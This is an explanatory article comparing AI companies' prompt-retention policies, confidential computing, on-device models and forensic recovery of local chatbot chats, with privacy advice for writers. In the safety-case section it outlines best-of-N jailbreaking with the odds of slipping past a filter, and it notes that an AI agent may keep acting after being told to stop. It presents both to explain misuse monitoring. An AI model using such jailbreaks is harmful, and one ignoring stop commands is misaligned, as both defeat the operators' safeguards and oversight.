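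Anthropic, however, tells Bedrock customers that the retained data "stays in AWS". Amazon's account dates from June, so the arrangement may have changed since. Until the two companies' accounts agree, it is safer for customers to assume that Anthropic can see the text.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and Willing reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike the rule and that it could lose business if its rivals did not adopt a similar one.

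OpenAI responded on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across a customer's related requests. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with a key that only the customer has. OpenAI receives a label for the type of activity and its severity, but not the text.

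Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system designed with more than 100 businesses, including large banks. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse, but it sends alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the text.

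Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep their Claude logs in their own cloud, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Customers also need people to read the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn and offered eligible customers ZDR in the meantime. It kept its retention requirement for most customers, although Willing's headline says it dropped it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum remains the default for all its strongest models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it added to the list on 9 November. The temporary ZDR offer, which Anthropic can withdraw, covers only the Fable models, and mainly customers' internal business applications.

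A writing app for the public would probably not qualify. If the app used Fable 5.2, Anthropic or its cloud partner would keep the novelist's chapter for at least 30 days. With an older Claude model and a ZDR agreement, they might not keep that copy.

OpenAI's promise is also conditional, because it can tell a ZDR customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible. It then keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs, which people do not review unless the law requires it. OpenAI can instead keep text that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, if it thinks this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies' rules are therefore closer than their announcements suggested, but OpenAI starts from zero retention and makes exceptions, while Anthropic starts from 30 days.

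### The safety case for keeping prompts

Both companies argue that some misuse is visible only across many requests. The Next Web gives the example of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that somebody is preparing a cyberattack.

Anthropic's clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99.5% of the variations, an attacker who sends 300 still has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Checking each request separately may reveal nothing unusual, but 300 near-copies in a row are obvious.

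This example does not by itself justify keeping text for a month, because an attacker could send 300 variations within minutes. Anthropic's other examples better support a longer period. They include state espionage and data extortion, which can involve many accounts over several weeks, and the use of stolen login details, which is easier to notice when the company knows what an account normally does. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also needs some context over time to detect risks. OpenAI adds that an AI agent may keep acting after a user tells it to stop, which checking a single message could miss.

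Attackers can steal stored text, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI, which did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The article also criticizes both companies for not having defined what they count as unsafe or published independent audits of their systems. Even if no employee can read the text, the company's software has to decrypt it to look for misuse.

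By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations. Anthropic logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log.

The safety case is plausible, particularly for models that can carry out cyberattacks, but neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks that long-term monitoring caught and single-request checks missed. Nearly all the people whose text a company keeps have done nothing wrong, and the novelist gains little from having her chapter stored. But a company can't exempt harmless users in advance without also exempting attackers who look harmless.

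Storing the data with the customer is a reasonable compromise for a bank, which already keeps its own records, but it helps the novelist less. If her writing app adopted Anthropic's new system, the app's company would hold the monitoring copy of chapter nine. Anthropic could no longer leak that copy, but the app's company could, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

### How a sealed processor hides text from its operator

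Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that standard encryption does not protect text while a model processes it, so the operator of an ordinary server can see the text in memory. A sealed processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), prevents this. Using one is called confidential computing.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a version for features such as message summaries. In outline, a request works like this:

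1. The phone connects through another company's relay, so Meta does not see the user's IP address.
2. The sealed processor produces a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into the hardware. This step is called attestation.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public record that an outside company keeps. If they don't match, the phone sends nothing.
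4. The phone and the sealed processor agree on a temporary key that Meta does not have, and the phone encrypts the request with it.
5. The processor decrypts the request in its protected memory, where the model reads it and writes a reply. Anyone who looks at that memory from outside sees only encrypted data.
6. The processor encrypts the reply, and only the phone can open it.

The operator owns the machine and supplies the model but cannot see the text, as long as the hardware and software work as intended. To make the server save a copy, an employee would need to change its software. That would change the fingerprint, and the phone would not connect.

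The fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. If the approved program saved every prompt, the check would still succeed, so outside experts need to be able to inspect the code. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that offers sealed processing to businesses, plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the app on their phone, which handles the text before encryption. Researchers have broken sealed processors several times, often with physical access to the machine.

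Writing for the EFF in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not make AI features fully compatible with secure messaging. Apps such as Signal assume that only the people in a conversation can read it, and end-to-end encryption supports this with mathematical guarantees. Sending a message to an AI model, even one inside a TEE, adds another place where the text is readable. The objection is strong for messaging, where the other person may not have agreed to involve an AI, but weaker for a chatbot, whose user would otherwise send the text to an ordinary server.

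Some consumer chatbots already use this approach. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, is building one called Confer. It encrypts chats with a key that stays on the user's device, and people with the technical knowledge can check the code on its servers, according to *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The browser company Brave offers similar protection in its assistant Leo, according to *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*. That announcement covers conversations with one open model, GLM, so users should check which model they have selected.

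OpenAI is moving in the same direction for businesses. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers. The pilot runs OpenAI's most capable models on sealed hardware, so customers could get strong privacy without using a weaker model. OpenAI has not offered it to people with personal accounts.

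Another method keeps the text encrypted while the model processes it. On 30 November, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which uses fully homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers. The user's device encrypts the question, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The operator would learn nothing even if it fully controlled the hardware.

The drawback is speed. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, writes that Bel-0 runs a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at two tokens a second. That is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, but a 500-word reply would still take over five minutes. Belfort also warns people not to enter real sensitive data into this preview, so it is not yet an option for chapter nine.

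### Models on the user's own device

When a person runs a model on their own laptop or phone, the text isn't sent to anyone, so no company can train on it, sell it or hand it to a court. *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, lists privacy as one of four reasons to run models this way, along with avoiding the delay of contacting a distant server. The user needs a reasonably powerful device, and a model small enough to run on it will usually write less well than the strongest commercial models.

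AI programs that run on the user's own computer still leave copies of prompts there. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) tested three, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on two operating systems. The researchers entered ten prompts in each, shut the computer down and searched its disk. Ollama keeps a history file, and LM Studio saves each conversation in a separate file. With llama.cpp, prompts can end up in the computer's record of typed commands. Anyone with access to an unlocked laptop could read these files, and automatic backup might copy them to a cloud service. The novelist should encrypt her disk and exclude these folders from backups.

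Deleting a chat on a phone can also leave its text in working memory. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool, ORISA, to recover such chats for criminal investigations (*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*). They began with Iris, an Android app advertised as privacy-focused. Iris saved no chats to the phone's storage, but when they deleted a conversation, the app discarded only its reference to the data, which stayed in memory until something overwrote it.

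ORISA looks for the conversation's list of tokens, which it can turn back into text. It also looks for the key-value cache, the saved calculations that let a model continue a conversation without reprocessing it.

The team tested ten Android apps, each with three small models and two sizes of context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). In each of the 60 set-ups, they held a conversation of about 1,050 tokens, deleted it in the app and copied the app's memory. ORISA recovered every token still inside the context window and about 38% of the older tokens outside it, according to the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives 33%. Based on the detailed results, it recovered about 617 tokens in total, or 58% of an average conversation.

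The windows were only 256 or 512 tokens. A short chat would fit entirely inside a larger window, so ORISA could probably recover all of it.

The tool can also load the recovered data into a new session and let an investigator question the model. The researchers had planted short facts in the conversations, and the models in these new sessions listed 46 of them on average, compared with the 27 that had still been inside the original window.

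Xu and colleagues call the revived model's answers credible evidence because, in a separate test, it gave the same right and wrong answers as the original session. This shows that the recovery was accurate, but the model still invented answers to 26 of the 150 questions about things nobody had told it. The recovered text is much better evidence of what a person wrote than the model's later answers about it.

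ORISA works only if the app is still running when investigators seize the phone and they can copy the phone's memory. Police often use specialised tools for this. Closing the app completely or restarting the phone after deleting a chat should therefore remove most of the risk, though few people would think to do so. But an attacker needs the phone itself, whereas a breach at a chatbot company can expose millions of people at once.

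### Christakis's Sealed Mode

People who discuss their health with a chatbot often want it to remember their condition, so a temporary chat does not suit them. Many also cannot run a model themselves. Christakis's proposal for them, Sealed Mode, is a separate, clearly labelled part of an ordinary chatbot, such as "Health & Wellbeing", with its own rules.

With the user's permission, the sealed part of the chatbot could keep a profile of the user's conditions, medicines and allergies. The user could view or delete the profile at any time, and the rest of the chatbot could not use it. The company would never pick sealed chats at random for quality checks. Staff could read one only in exceptional cases under written criteria, and the company would record who opened it.

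Christakis takes seriously the objection that people planning crimes might use such a mode to avoid safety checks. The chatbot would refuse questions unrelated to health, and software would still check for dangers such as an imminent risk of self-harm. These safeguards address much of the objection, but somebody could disguise a harmful request as a medical one, and the company would have less information for noticing patterns.

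He suggests that sealed processors could enforce the rules and cites WhatsApp's system and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple launched in 2024, as proof that they work at consumer scale. He leaves open who should check that a company keeps its promises. Companies could make a public commitment, which would be quick but hard to verify. An industry standard would take time to write, and certification by a regulator would be the most credible but might not keep up with changes to the product.

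A health-only mode would not cover the novelist's courtroom scene. Christakis thinks the idea could extend to legal questions and other conversations whose exposure would do severe harm, but he does not discuss fiction.

### A poem, a novel and a patient's story

If the novelist wants a funny poem for a colleague's retirement, a temporary chat is enough. The company may keep the text for up to 30 days, but a leak would cause mild embarrassment at most. If she wanted to return to the poem later, she could use an ordinary chat with training turned off. A local model wouldn't be worth the evening it would take to set up.

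The unpublished novel is worth more effort to protect, because she will work on it for months and a leak could spoil its publication. Temporary chats are a poor fit because she needs her drafts to stay available. For most chapters, a writing tool that encrypts stories before uploading them, as NovelAI does, would protect her stored drafts, though the model's servers would still briefly process each passage unencrypted.

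Chapter nine needs more protection because it could identify her brother. A local model on an encrypted laptop would keep it away from every company. If the local model's suggestions were too weak, a chatbot on a sealed processor would be the next best choice. If she wanted one of the strongest commercial models, she could first change the family details on her own computer, then paste only the scene she needed help with into a temporary chat. She should keep her own copy of the manuscript whichever service she uses.

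Suppose a friend of hers, a hospital doctor, wants to write a story based on a patient. The patient has not chosen any of these services and might recognise themselves in the story. Removing the name is not enough, because a rare illness, a job and a family quarrel can together identify someone. The doctor should change those details before entering the text into any model and ask for the patient's consent before publishing.

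A personal chatbot account is the wrong place for the original facts, even with training turned off, because the company could still store them and staff might read them. The hospital may have a business account with strict retention terms, but it probably bought it for patient care and administration, not for writing fiction. In the United States, a company that handles patient records for a hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI signs these with some customers, but they exclude some features, including live web search.

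The doctor's safest choice is therefore to run a local model on an encrypted computer, delete its history files, and turn off backups for the folder that holds them. If that is too much trouble, she could write the story without AI.
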